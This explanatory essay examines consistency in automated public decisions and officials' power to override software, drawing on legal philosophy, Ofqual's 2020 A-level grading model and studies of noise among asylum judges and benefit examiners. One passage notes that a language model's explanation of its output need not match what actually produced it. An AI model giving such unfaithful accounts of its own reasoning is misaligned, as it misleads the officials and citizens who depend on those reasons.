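# Consistent rule-following in automated public decisions and the human power to override them

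## What are ex-ante rules, automated public decisions and human overrides?

An ex-ante rule is fixed and knowable before the cases it covers arise. Public bodies rely on such rules for frequent matters such as student grants, child benefit, visas, tax assessments and speeding fines. Each outcome is an administrative decision, which Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, describe as a legally binding decision on what is lawful in a particular citizen's or firm's case. The decision is automated to the extent that software produces it. An override is a human decision that replaces the software's output with a different outcome.

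Officials departed from rules long before they had computers, but software has changed who can do so and at what stage of the process.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when their content is decided. "Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit costs a fixed fine" is a rule, and a driver can work out the result before setting off. "Drive with due care" is a standard, because a court decides after the accident what due care required. Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in a case. For example, a council may decide whether to waive a parking charge, and within wide limits, either choice is lawful.

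The choice between rules and standards depends partly on cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to use, because each person has to work out what the standard requires and an adjudicator has to do it again afterwards. Kaplow also distinguished this choice from the one between simple and complex law. A rule with forty pages of exceptions is still a rule if those exceptions were written before the case arose. The familiar complaint that rules cover some people they shouldn't and leave out others is therefore partly a complaint about short rules.

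Suppose a council pays a home-help grant. An assessor fills in a form, the answers add up to a score, and under the published rule anyone who scores 60 or more has a right to the grant. Mrs Allen and Mr Brook both score 62, but the council gives her the grant and refuses him. Mrs Carter scores 58. The form's questions cover what an applicant can manage on an ordinary day, when she manages fairly well. None of them covers the seizures she has every few weeks, or the day or two after each one when she cannot safely cook or wash alone.

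Mr Brook can complain without a theory of good care, because the rule depends on the score and his score is the same as Mrs Allen's. In some legal systems he could also argue that the published policy gave him a legitimate expectation, which courts will protect unless there is good reason to defeat it. Mrs Carter's complaint is about the rule itself. She would probably succeed under a standard such as "anyone who cannot live safely at home without help", but an applicant with milder needs might also succeed under it because of a persuasive daughter and a sympathetic caseworker.

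### From the file to the screen to the system

In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky published a book on what he called street-level bureaucrats: police officers, social workers, teachers and other public employees who deal with citizens face to face and have considerable discretion. Lipsky argued that these employees make policy in practice, through their individual decisions and the routines they invent to cope with too much work.

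The Dutch student grants office once worked this way, as *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes. Before the office had computers, its officials knew most of their students, sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department occasionally saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford to pay for an education.

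Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and were at first used to store information and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it, and officials had less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they still formally assessed each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this type of office a screen-level bureaucracy. A detailed statute followed in 1986. From then on, clerks typed in the students' forms, the software produced and printed the decision, and nobody looked at the case unless the student lodged an objection. In the last stage, the system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data, and the remaining staff design the systems, manage the process, or answer questions and complaints.

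Many automated public decisions are now routine. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers in the Netherlands made 77% of child-benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. In Denmark, Roehl and Crompvoets put the fully automated share of decisions at 70 to 80% in three of the four fields they examined: illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation.

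Bovens and Zouridis acknowledged an obvious gain in fairness, since an expert system is not influenced by seeing which applicants came by car. They also pointed out that discretion had moved to system designers and the legal specialists working with them, who now decide what a vague word in the statute means for every applicant at once. The designers of the student finance system, for example, encoded an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis's account applies to what they call decision factories, offices that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. It fits best where the law has an if/then form. A statute that lists interests for an official to weigh is much harder to turn into code, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

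Automation has not always removed the caseworker's discretion. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that officials in automated agencies kept room for interpretation and that the technology concealed it. Officials can use this discretion most easily when entering data. An assessor who thinks Mrs Carter deserves the grant can tick "needs help with washing" where a colleague would have ticked "manages with difficulty". The software then adds up 61 points and awards the money, and the records show a correctly applied rule with no override.

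### Three kinds of software, and where the rule is

Automated public decisions can come from very different kinds of systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts government systems into five classes by what each allows officials, auditors and citizens to do. For rule-following, these classes reduce to three, depending on who wrote the rule.

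In a coded-rule system, programmers write the rule as code. Florida, Texas and California have used such systems to decide who is eligible for public benefits. The home-help rule would take one line: if the score is 60 or more, award the grant. The rule would then exist in both the council's published policy and the code, and the applicant's result would depend on the code. Rystrøm and colleagues note that the failures of the American systems typically came from rules that programmers had coded incorrectly. Faulty rules can also be hard to find. The Dutch child-benefit and tax systems had been added to over many years, and Zouridis and colleagues report that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

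A trained model applies a pattern that software has extracted from past data. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using logistic regression, a method that gives each recorded fact a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. The weights come from historical child-welfare records. Auditors can read them, though no legislator or manager chose them as policy. In more complicated models, even experts cannot usefully read the pattern. Amazon trained a recruitment tool on ten years of résumés and scrapped it after it had marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, although no line of code that someone could find and delete told it to do so.

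If the council replaced its points form with a model trained on the old files, the rule would be partly written and partly learned. The council would still set the threshold of 60, but the model would learn from those files how to score each case.

A language model is software that is trained on very large amounts of text and takes instructions in ordinary language. A council might use one to read doctors' letters and propose a score, or to draft the refusal letter. The rule is harder to locate here, because part of it is in the instructions and documents the council supplies and the rest is in the model's internal parameters, which an outside company produced and the council cannot inspect. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on models from external suppliers, sometimes gave business owners plainly wrong legal guidance, including that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips,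 even though the correct rule was public. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model will readily explain its output, but the explanation need not match what led to that output. A letter that cites the 60-point threshold is therefore weak evidence that the threshold decided the case. Language models can also carry out several steps on their own, querying databases as they go, and Estonia is rebuilding its government assistant, Bürokratt, to work this way.

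### Where the person stands

People can have different roles in any of these systems. The role with the most power is that of a caseworker who makes the decision with the system's advice. In the Danish job-retention scheme that Roehl and Crompvoets studied, software compiled the data and suggested procedural steps, while officials handled every case and spoke to people about returning to work after long illness. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, spent eight months in an American child-welfare agency where staff used four algorithms daily, and concluded that such tools should add to caseworkers' judgement, not try to replace it.

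A human in the loop must confirm, change or reject an automated output before it takes effect. Dutch grants officers in the early 1980s had this power on paper, but in practice they confirmed the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, may make this arrangement worse than it looks. Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that most errors occurred where an expert system supported only part of the decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis wondered whether the screen-level office might be the worst of the three types from a constitutional point of view.

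Other officials see a case only when somebody complains. This protects only citizens who know they have something to complain about. Mr Brook, for example, has to know both the threshold and his own score before he can tell that anything went wrong. Some officials see the case but have no power to change the result. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor who was satisfied that a traffic sign had been missing could reduce a speeding fine, but that year's reform removed this power.

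Some schemes automate only approvals and leave other cases to officials. Norway's immigration directorate did this for certain family-immigration and citizenship applications, and the European Union designed its travel-authorisation system, ETIAS, similarly. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes both schemes and a British tool that the Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. The Home Office said the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Officials did take the final decisions, but applicants of certain nationalities faced closer scrutiny, waited longer and were more likely to be refused. Authorities have a reason to emphasise the official's role, because European data-protection law reserves some of its safeguards for decisions made without meaningful human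 involvement.

In many agencies, software also determines which cases reach a person. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a survey of that country's law on automated decisions, write that technology lets civil servants concentrate on atypical cases and on work that needs judgement and empathy. This division of labour is sensible as long as the atypical cases look atypical. Mrs Carter's case looks ordinary because her form is complete and her score is clear. A system that sends only incomplete or suspicious files to an official would refuse her without anyone reading about the seizures.

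### Four senses of consistency

Consistency means giving the same outcome to cases that are alike in the ways the rule specifies, regardless of who decides or when. This definition involves several comparisons, and a system can pass one but fail another.

Mr Brook's result, compared with Mrs Allen's, lacks consistency between applicants. Consistency between officials means that two caseworkers, given Mr Brook's papers separately, would reach the same answer. Consistency over time means that his papers would get the same result in March and in September if the rule had not changed in between. A software update in June could change the result. Consistency between the published rule and the outcome can be checked without a second applicant, official or date. If a programmer had typed 65 instead of 60, the council would refuse both Mrs Allen and Mr Brook in every office and every month of the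 year, and each refusal would break its own rule.

An override is corrective when it replaces a wrong output with a right one, as when a caseworker spots Mr Brook's refusal and awards the grant. Cancelling Mrs Allen's award on a hunch is a harmful override. Mrs Carter's case is harder to classify because refusing her passes all four tests. Granting her the money departs from the published rule and treats her differently from any other applicant on 58 points whose equally serious trouble never came to a caseworker's notice. Whether that override is corrective or harmful depends on whether the "right" output is the one the rule gives or the one that serves the rule's purpose.

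Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses for people in Mrs Carter's position. These legal provisions let an official depart from a rule when its result would be unreasonably harsh. Such a clause would make the grant to her lawful. But "unreasonably harsh" is a standard, and two caseworkers may well read it differently.

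## Why does fairness call for rules set in advance and applied alike?

Mr Brook scored 62, the same as Mrs Allen, but the council refused him. Most people see at once that something has gone wrong, but they may not agree on what. Perhaps the council treated two similar people differently, or broke its word to Mr Brook, or an official took a dislike to him. In his case, all three complaints support the same conclusion. Once officials start making exceptions, one complaint may apply without the others, because an exception can be unequal without breaking anyone's trust, or kind without being impartial.

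### Like cases and relevant differences

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), put the precept "treat like cases alike and different cases differently" at the centre of justice, but added that it is incomplete. Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so an official cannot use the precept until somebody has settled which similarities count. A rule settles this, as the home-help rule does by counting the applicant's score and not their accent, car or daughter. On Hart's account, applying a rule justly simply means taking seriously that the same general rule covers every case, and keeping prejudice, interest and whim out of it.

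In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called the regular and impartial administration of public rules "justice as regularity". He also argued that it is often better for officials to apply even unjust rules consistently, because people living under a bad rule then at least know what it demands and can try to protect themselves. If officials also treated them arbitrarily, they would lose that small security.

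The American philosopher David Lyons found a gap in this kind of reasoning in "On Formal Justice" (1973). Treating like cases alike requires applying some standard uniformly, but that standard need not be the law in force. Suppose a statute bars members of one church from the home-help grant, and a caseworker pays them anyway, every time. She has departed from the law but still treated like cases alike. The reason she should follow the law must therefore be something else, perhaps the authority of an elected council or the plans people have made around its rules.

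Few bad rules are obvious. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, whose rules put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents. Helping those households seems closer to the basic goal of housing assistance, and the record seldom explains the choice. An authority could apply that ranking flawlessly for years, whether or not it was a mistake. A caseworker who thought it was one might be right, or might have missed a deliberate decision to honour military service.

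Peter Westen, an American law professor, went further than Lyons in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982). Westen argued that people are alike only under some rule or for some purpose. "Treat them alike" therefore means "apply the rule to both", and once the council has applied its rule, equality adds nothing. On this view, Mr Brook's real grievance is that he scored 62 and the rule's threshold is 60, and Mrs Allen's case is only evidence for that grievance.

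That seems right for rules that leave the official no choice, but less convincing where the official has discretion. No rule entitles a driver whose car broke down in the bay to have the parking charge waived. But once the council has waived the charge for another driver for the same reason, this driver can fairly ask why he has to pay, which he could not have done before. Westen's critics, including Kent Greenawalt, defended a role for equality in cases of roughly this kind. There are many such cases, since they include many of the situations in which officials have a lawful power to override.

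### Rules that people can plan by

Mr Brook would still have a complaint if Mrs Allen had never applied. Lon Fuller explained why in *The Morality of Law* (1964) through the story of King Rex, who wants to be a great lawgiver but fails in eight ways. Among other failures, Rex decides cases one at a time with no pattern, keeps his code secret, and makes rules that apply to past actions. When he finally publishes a decent code, his judgments bear no relation to it. Fuller drew eight requirements from these failures, and the last is that official action must match the declared rule. The requirement rests on a kind of bargain in which a government announces the rules by which it will judge people, and people take the trouble to follow them. An official who then decides by something else breaks that bargain, regardless of how others are treated.

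In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Friedrich Hayek argued that a state should act under rules it has fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use its coercive powers and plan accordingly. He compared such rules to the rule of the road. It hardly matters whether everyone drives on the left or the right, but the rule has to hold in every case, even one where it seems unjust, because other drivers depend on it.

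Joseph Raz, in "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977), agreed that law must be able to guide people. He linked this to human dignity, because respecting people partly means treating them as capable of planning their future. But he thought the rule of law could also serve unjust ends. He compared it to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife good at cutting whatever its owner cuts. A state that practised racial segregation, for example, could announce its rules clearly and keep to them.

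The planning argument fits a speed limit well but Mrs Carter's case less well, since her seizures did not depend on the 60-point threshold. She may still have decisions that depend on the grant, such as whether to give up her flat and move in with her sister. Barocas and colleagues count disrupting people's life plans as one of the two injustices of inconsistent decisions, the other being unequal treatment itself. But the argument applies more strongly to some overrides than to others. An official who cancels Mrs Allen's award upsets a plan she made in reliance on the rule, whereas giving Mrs Carter a grant on 58 points upsets nobody's plan unless the budget is fixed and somebody further down the list goes without. Anyone who objects to that second override has to rely mainly on equal treatment or impartiality.

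### Deciding without regard to persons

Max Weber, the German sociologist, described the ideal official in *Economy and Society* (1922) as someone who decides without regard to persons. He argued that a bureaucracy works better the more completely it removes love, hatred and every other personal feeling that nobody can calculate. The Dutch department head who watched students arrive by car was the sort of official Weber's model excludes.

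Barocas and colleagues use Weber to answer a common defence of algorithms, that humans are biased and inscrutable too. That defence compares software with one person's mind, but individuals rarely make hiring, credit and benefit decisions entirely at their own discretion. They work in offices with written procedures, duties to give reasons and routes of appeal, which organisations created because individuals are unreliable. Software that replaces the office should therefore meet the office's standards, which are higher than those of a clerk acting alone.

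Weber thought impersonal administration served some people better than others. He observed that people without property gain little from formal equality before the law and from predictable officials. They may want someone to look at their actual need.

Applying a rule impartially also doesn't guarantee that the rule makes sense. Barocas and colleagues distinguish decisions that are arbitrary because they follow no fixed scheme from those that are arbitrary because the scheme has no good reason behind it. In their example, a coach picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes, which is arbitrary even if the coach does it with perfect consistency. A coded-rule system directly addresses the first problem but not the second.

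Still, consistency is worth a good deal. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, Williams says that hunches, prejudices and even a favourite football team's results can sway human deciders. While recognising the dangers of automation, Williams finds it hard to see how more systematic and consistent decisions could be a step in the wrong direction. A reader can accept this and still ask whether a given system should exist. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) puts that question first, distinguishing legitimacy, which concerns whether a system should have power over people at all, from fairness, which concerns how it uses that power.

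### When the rule misses its purpose

Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), imagined a restaurant that bans dogs after one of them has annoyed the diners. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a guide dog that would have annoyed nobody, and under-inclusive because it lets in a shouting customer. Schauer argued that every rule has both faults, because a rule has to rely on a fact that people can check, and no such fact matches the rule's purpose exactly. The home-help rule misses Mrs Carter, and it probably pays for help for some people on 61 points whose families already do everything for them.

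Schauer argued that an official who follows a rule except where it fails its purpose isn't following a rule at all, only using it as a reminder. One reason to bind officials more tightly is that those who look past the rule to its purpose will sometimes misjudge the purpose or the facts. If their mistakes would be more frequent or more serious than the rule's, a body that wants the best results overall should make them keep to the rule, even in some cases where the result is plainly wrong. Rules also divide up power, so a caseworker who sees that the threshold is too high may still not be the person who should change it. The argument from officials' mistakes depends on how well they actually judge, which is an empirical question.

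Schauer later applied the same thinking to the demand that officials treat people as individuals. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this demand with a skilled driver whose insurer charges her more because red sports cars crash more often. The driver says the insurer should judge her, not her car. But an insurer that looked at her driving record would still be comparing her with other people who have similar records. She is asking the insurer to consider one more fact. Schauer thought decision-makers may leave out such facts if collecting them costs more than it is worth.

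Barocas and colleagues point out that automation changes this calculation. People are often able and eager to supply the missing fact with almost no effort, but the software has no field for it. They describe an automated assessment for state-provided care that asked about foot problems, where the assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. Mrs Carter could also explain her seizures in two sentences if anyone asked.

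Mrs Carter needs what Aristotle called equity, which he described in the *Nicomachean Ethics* as a correction of the law where the law fails because it is general. He attributed the fault to the nature of the subject rather than to the law or the lawgiver, since on some matters no general statement is right every time. The judge should then decide as the lawgiver would have decided if present. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. To apply Aristotle's test, Mrs Carter's caseworker would ask what the council would have written if it had considered illnesses that come and go, rather than what she herself would like to give.

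Aristotle also supplied much of the case against equity in the *Rhetoric*. He argued that well-made laws should leave as little as possible to judges. Lawgivers have a long time to think, and they consider the future and people in general, whereas judges decide quickly about someone standing in front of them, and friendship, hatred or self-interest may cloud their judgment. He seems to have wanted equity only where there are gaps in the law.

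Equity requires consistency too. If Mrs Carter should have the grant because of her seizures, then so should anyone else with the same pattern of illness. Her caseworker has in effect found a more detailed rule. But even under a hardship clause, nobody has written that rule down, so a colleague may refuse a case like hers the same afternoon.

### One arbitrary decision and thousands of identical ones

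Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argue that arbitrariness does not in itself make a decision wrong, at least when a private employer or lender makes it. They consider several things "arbitrary" might mean. If it means unpredictable, a job applicant has no general right to predict an employer's decisions, although an employer who has advertised certain criteria may owe it to applicants to use them. If it means unconstrained by rules, the complaint rarely applies to an algorithm. The most plausible meaning is that the selection method serves the employer's own aims badly. But then a rejected applicant would be claiming that the employer owed it to her to pursue its profits more efficiently, and it is hard to see why it would. Racial discrimination or a broken promise does wrong her, but calling the decision arbitrary doesn't help explain why.

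On this argument, an employer who insists on purple shoelaces is foolish, and the applicant can try the next employer. But the next employer may use the same software. Creel and Hellman note that over a third of the hundred largest American companies had bought candidate screening from a single provider. A quirk in such a system can lead many firms to reject the same person, and rival systems may share the quirk if their developers trained them on the same data. Exclusion from a large part of the job market is a serious harm, whatever its cause, so it needs a justification. An arbitrary pattern cannot justify it, and even a pattern that serves employers' interests may not if the exclusion is severe.

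Their remedy is to make the outcomes less uniform on purpose. If 1,000 people apply for jobs and ten are well qualified, one trained model might pick all of the ten except Juan, and another all except Alice. Each model classifies 999 applicants correctly, so an employer has no reason to prefer either, but if every employer uses the first, Juan never gets an interview. If software chooses at random between the two models for each decision, both Juan and Alice have a chance, and accuracy stays the same.

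Barocas and colleagues are stricter about single decisions. They argue that when the stakes are high, a decision-maker owes people a justification out of respect for their interests, even if they could apply to other employers. The disagreement matters less for public bodies, because people usually have no other council to try. For this reason, they observe, the law often requires government to have a rational basis for its decisions. A national benefits system is uniform from the first day, so a fault in it affects everyone to whom it applies.

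That does not make randomness a good idea for the home-help grant, because the rule gives a right to everyone on 60 points or more and a lottery would take it from some of them. Random choice suits jobs, school places and other scarce things for which several people qualify equally well. In both kinds of decision, Creel and Hellman point out, if an official may follow the algorithm for some applicants and ignore it for others, the algorithm and the official together make up the procedure. Checking whether like cases are treated alike therefore requires examining both together.

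### Consistent with what? The A-level grades of 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. English universities choose students largely by their A levels, which pupils take at about 18, so hundreds of thousands of people needed grades for exams they would not sit. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, to keep standards steady and the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years.

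For every student in every subject, teachers submitted the grade the student would most likely have achieved and the student's rank within the school. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the statistical model that combined these with other data. The model predicted a spread of grades for each school in each subject from the school's recent results, then adjusted it for how well that year's students had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors. It assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. In reasonably large classes, the teachers' own grades had almost no effect on the results.

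Ofqual had good reasons for not just using the teachers' grades. Earlier research suggested that about a third of teachers' estimates were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low, though teachers ranked their students fairly accurately. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a student would do on a good day. Using the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Equal treatment was also a strong argument against using them, because schools differed in how generous they were, and students of strict teachers would have lost out to students of lenient ones.

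The results came out on 13 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) later reported that the model had lowered the teacher's grade for 39.1% of 718,276 A-level entries, left it unchanged for 58.7% and raised it for 2.2%. Of 274,566 students, 192,376 had at least one grade that differed from their teacher's, and for 177,196 of them every change was downward.

Whether this was consistent depends on the comparison.

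| Comparison | What the model did |
|---|---|
| This year with earlier years | Kept national results close to 2019, with a rise of about 2.4% at grade A and above |
| Each school with its own past | Predicted results from the school's record and made no allowance for a school that was improving |
| One school's standard with another's | Removed differences in teachers' generosity, except in small classes |
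| A student's grade with her own work | Used her work only through her rank |

If the model predicts four grades of A or above for a history class of thirty, the student her teachers rank fifth gets a B, however good her essays are. At a school with a stronger record, a student with the same essays might rank fifth and get an A. She also cannot affect the results of the students who sat the exam before her. Ofqual tested the model on GCSE English, the exam that pupils take at about 16, and found that its predictions for schools changed less from year to year than real results had.

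Ofqual tested the model's accuracy on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. The tests assumed that students had been ranked correctly. Even a one-grade error may decide whether a student gets a university place.

Very small classes were also treated differently. No model can reliably predict results for a handful of students, so these groups kept their teachers' grades, which were generous on average. According to Ofqual's figures, about 8% of entries from independent (fee-paying) schools were in such groups, compared with fewer than 1% from sixth-form colleges, which are large state colleges for 16- to 19-year-olds. The share of entries at grade A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points in the independent schools and 0.2 points in the sixth-form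 colleges. Each exception had a sensible statistical reason, but the pattern still favoured schools that could afford small classes.

Ofqual found no evidence that the grades were systematically biased against disadvantaged students or those with legally protected characteristics. That finding addresses only complaints about bias between groups. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that research on fair algorithms has focused on differences between groups and neglected what the state owes each person, including an explanation and a way to appeal. A student whose result was downgraded could accept that the model was not biased against any group and still object that nobody had looked at her work.

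The students also had only an outline of the rules in advance, which gave them little to plan by. They knew that the model would use their school's past results, but Ofqual published the detailed requirements on the same day as the grades.

Four days later the government and Ofqual gave way. Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, said that the approach had "caused real anguish and damaged public confidence", and announced that students would receive the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. In effect, this overrode some 280,000 outputs at once. It restored the judgement of people who knew the students, but gave up consistency with other years. The share of entries at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* put the average gain over previous years at around half a grade.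 Students whose teachers had graded strictly kept those grades unless the model's were higher. Nobody can say whether the override was corrective or harmful for any single student, because the exam that would have shown it never took place.

The main purpose of the regulators' models was consistency, but the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review* reports that the regulators had to abandon them over "significant inconsistencies" in the results.

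### What people regard as fair

Ofqual had consulted the public on its plans in advance. Of those who responded, 89% agreed with the aims of the process, and 54% agreed with giving more weight to statistical expectations than to teachers' grades. People who approve of a principle may feel differently about its results, particularly when those results affect them.

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure's fairness by six criteria: whether it is consistent across persons and over time, suppresses bias, uses accurate information, allows correction, represents those it affects and meets ordinary ethical standards. He expected the weight of consistency to vary with the situation. In a 1988 study by Tom Tyler, Chicago residents judged the fairness of their own dealings with police and courts more by whether the authorities had been honest and had tried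 to be fair than by whether other people had received the same treatment. One likely reason is that people seldom know how others were treated.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, report that participants judged human deciders fairer than automated ones in most of the many experiments comparing the two. According to this research, this is partly because people think a human can consider things that don't fit into numbers, and partly because they think a human is easier to persuade. The first belief is an argument for equity, but the second is a worry for anyone who cares about impartiality, since some applicants are much more persuasive than others.

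Comparisons between software alone and software with a human have given less clear results. Two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness when a person only supervised the system. Yurrita and colleagues tried a stronger human role. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers about the kind of software Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal rentals. Twenty judged the decision-maker's integrity by the basis for the decision and wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken.

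The researchers then showed 223 people one of eight versions of a scenario. In half of the versions, the software sent warning letters by itself, and in the other half it flagged addresses for a civil servant, who decided. The software either checked set conditions or calculated a probability, and it used either public records or camera footage. Participants rated the civil servant with software as clearly more able and more benevolent than software alone. On a scale from -3 to 3, however, both benevolence ratings were below the neutral midpoint, at -0.49 for the civil servant with software and -1.68 for software alone. Perceived integrity did not differ significantly between software that used rules and software that used probabilities, despite what the interviewees had said. Ratings of ability and integrity, but not benevolence, predicted how fair people found the whole process.

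The experiment somewhat supports the idea that people want an official with real power over the outcome. It cannot show whether they would still want one after learning how that official had treated someone else. Each participant read about only one way of deciding, and none saw the civil servant warn one host and excuse another for the same thing.

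## How consistent are human officials when they decide alone?

Anyone who wants officials to be able to overrule software needs to know how consistently officials decide without it. If two caseworkers would usually reach the same decision about the same person, an override applies a judgement that other caseworkers would share. But if they would often disagree, an override may only replace the rule with a decision that depends on which caseworker handles the case.

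### Measuring disagreement

The simplest way to measure consistency is to show several officials the same thing. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, reported a test of this kind in "Does Peer Review Work?" (2017). Food-safety inspectors in King County, Washington, visited premises in pairs and filled in their forms separately. They disagreed 60% of the time, even though they saw identical conditions.

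Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised a version of this method for whole organisations in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. In a noise audit, an organisation asks many of its professionals to judge the same realistic cases independently, then measures how much their answers differ. The audit does not require knowing the right answer. Executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters' premiums for the same customer to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

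Noise is separate from bias, which is an average error in one direction. A council whose assessors all score applicants ten points too low is biased but not noisy. Kahneman and colleagues also split noise into parts. If one assessor gives every applicant about five points fewer than her colleagues do, this difference in general severity is level noise. A colleague of average severity may still mark down people who live with a relative. This is pattern noise, which appears only in certain cases. Pattern noise also includes occasion noise, where the same assessor would give Mr Brook's file 62 on Monday and 58 on Friday.

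In a 1981 study, 208 American federal judges chose sentences for 16 invented cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and the judges' sentences for a given case had a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of about 3.4 years. Differences in the judges' average severity (level noise) and differences in how they reacted to particular defendants (pattern noise) each had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. (These combine as squares, so 2.4² + 2.4² is roughly 3.4².) Making every judge equally severe on average would therefore have removed only half of the squared variation.

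Decisions about invented cases have no real consequences, which weakens them as evidence. Real cases are usually decided only once, so researchers look for offices that assign them at random. Over time each official there receives a similar mix of cases, so large differences in their decisions must come from the officials. This method mainly detects differences in severity. A judge who grants 88% of claims and one who grants 5% would disagree on at least 83 of every 100 if they decided the same claims. But two judges who each grant half could agree on every claim or on none, and their grant rates would be the same either way.

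### Asylum and the assigned judge

American immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, decide whether asylum applicants have a well-founded fear of persecution at home, which is a standard rather than a rule. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 of these judges. They compared applicants of the same nationality in the same court, because conditions differ so much between countries. Colombians in Miami had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

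In the same data, female judges granted 54% of asylum claims and male judges 37%, and the difference remained among judges with similar careers (Pickens, 2019, *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*).

The range among asylum judges has stayed wide. In 2007 figures from TRAC, an American research organisation that collects government records, New York judges' denial rates ran from 9.5% to 91.6%. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) covers six years of decisions up to August 2025, in which the most generous judge in San Francisco granted 97.1% of claims and the least generous 4.8%. In New York the figures were 92.4% and 2.6%. These comparisons are rougher than the Miami one, because a judge who mostly hears detained people without lawyers will probably deny more claims than a colleague who doesn't, regardless of temperament.

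More recent figures show why agreement is a poor test of whether decisions are right. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges denied 94.1% of asylum cases in June 2026. When judges deny nearly every case, their denial rates can't differ much. Over two fiscal years, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, about 38% of the number employed at the end of fiscal 2024. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that the president removed judges with high grant rates. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the start, by an average of 33 percentage points. Policies and caseloads also changed over those years, so the figures don't isolate the judges' own attitudes. Still, an applicant could have faced very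 different odds before the same judge in fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2026.

The Miami judges at 5% and 88% cannot both have applied the law correctly to similar claims. Their rates alone don't show which of them was closer, or whether both were wrong. Someone would have to reread the files or learn what happened to the people sent home. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues preferred better training and stronger, more independent appeals rather than quotas, which would have pulled judges towards an average that might itself be wrong. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration-law scholar Stephen Legomsky reached the controversial conclusion that people sometimes have to live with inconsistency, and that he warned against drastic remedies.

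### Disability benefits and child protection

Margaret Taylor observed in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* that scholars of disability benefits had already seen disparities like those in the asylum findings. When the Social Security Administration denies a disability claim, the claimant can appeal to one of its administrative law judges. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined appeals from 2007 to 2015 in *Social Security Disability* (2017). It estimated that a typical claimant's chance of success could vary by up to 46 percentage points between judges, after allowing for recorded differences between claimants and hearing offices.

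A gap that large can exist even when most claims would get the same result from any official. In "Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?" (2013), the economists Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand studied the examiners who decide claims at an earlier stage. They estimated that the choice of examiner could change the result for about 23% of applicants. The other cases were clear enough that strict and generous examiners would have agreed. An applicant like Mrs Carter would fall in the 23%.

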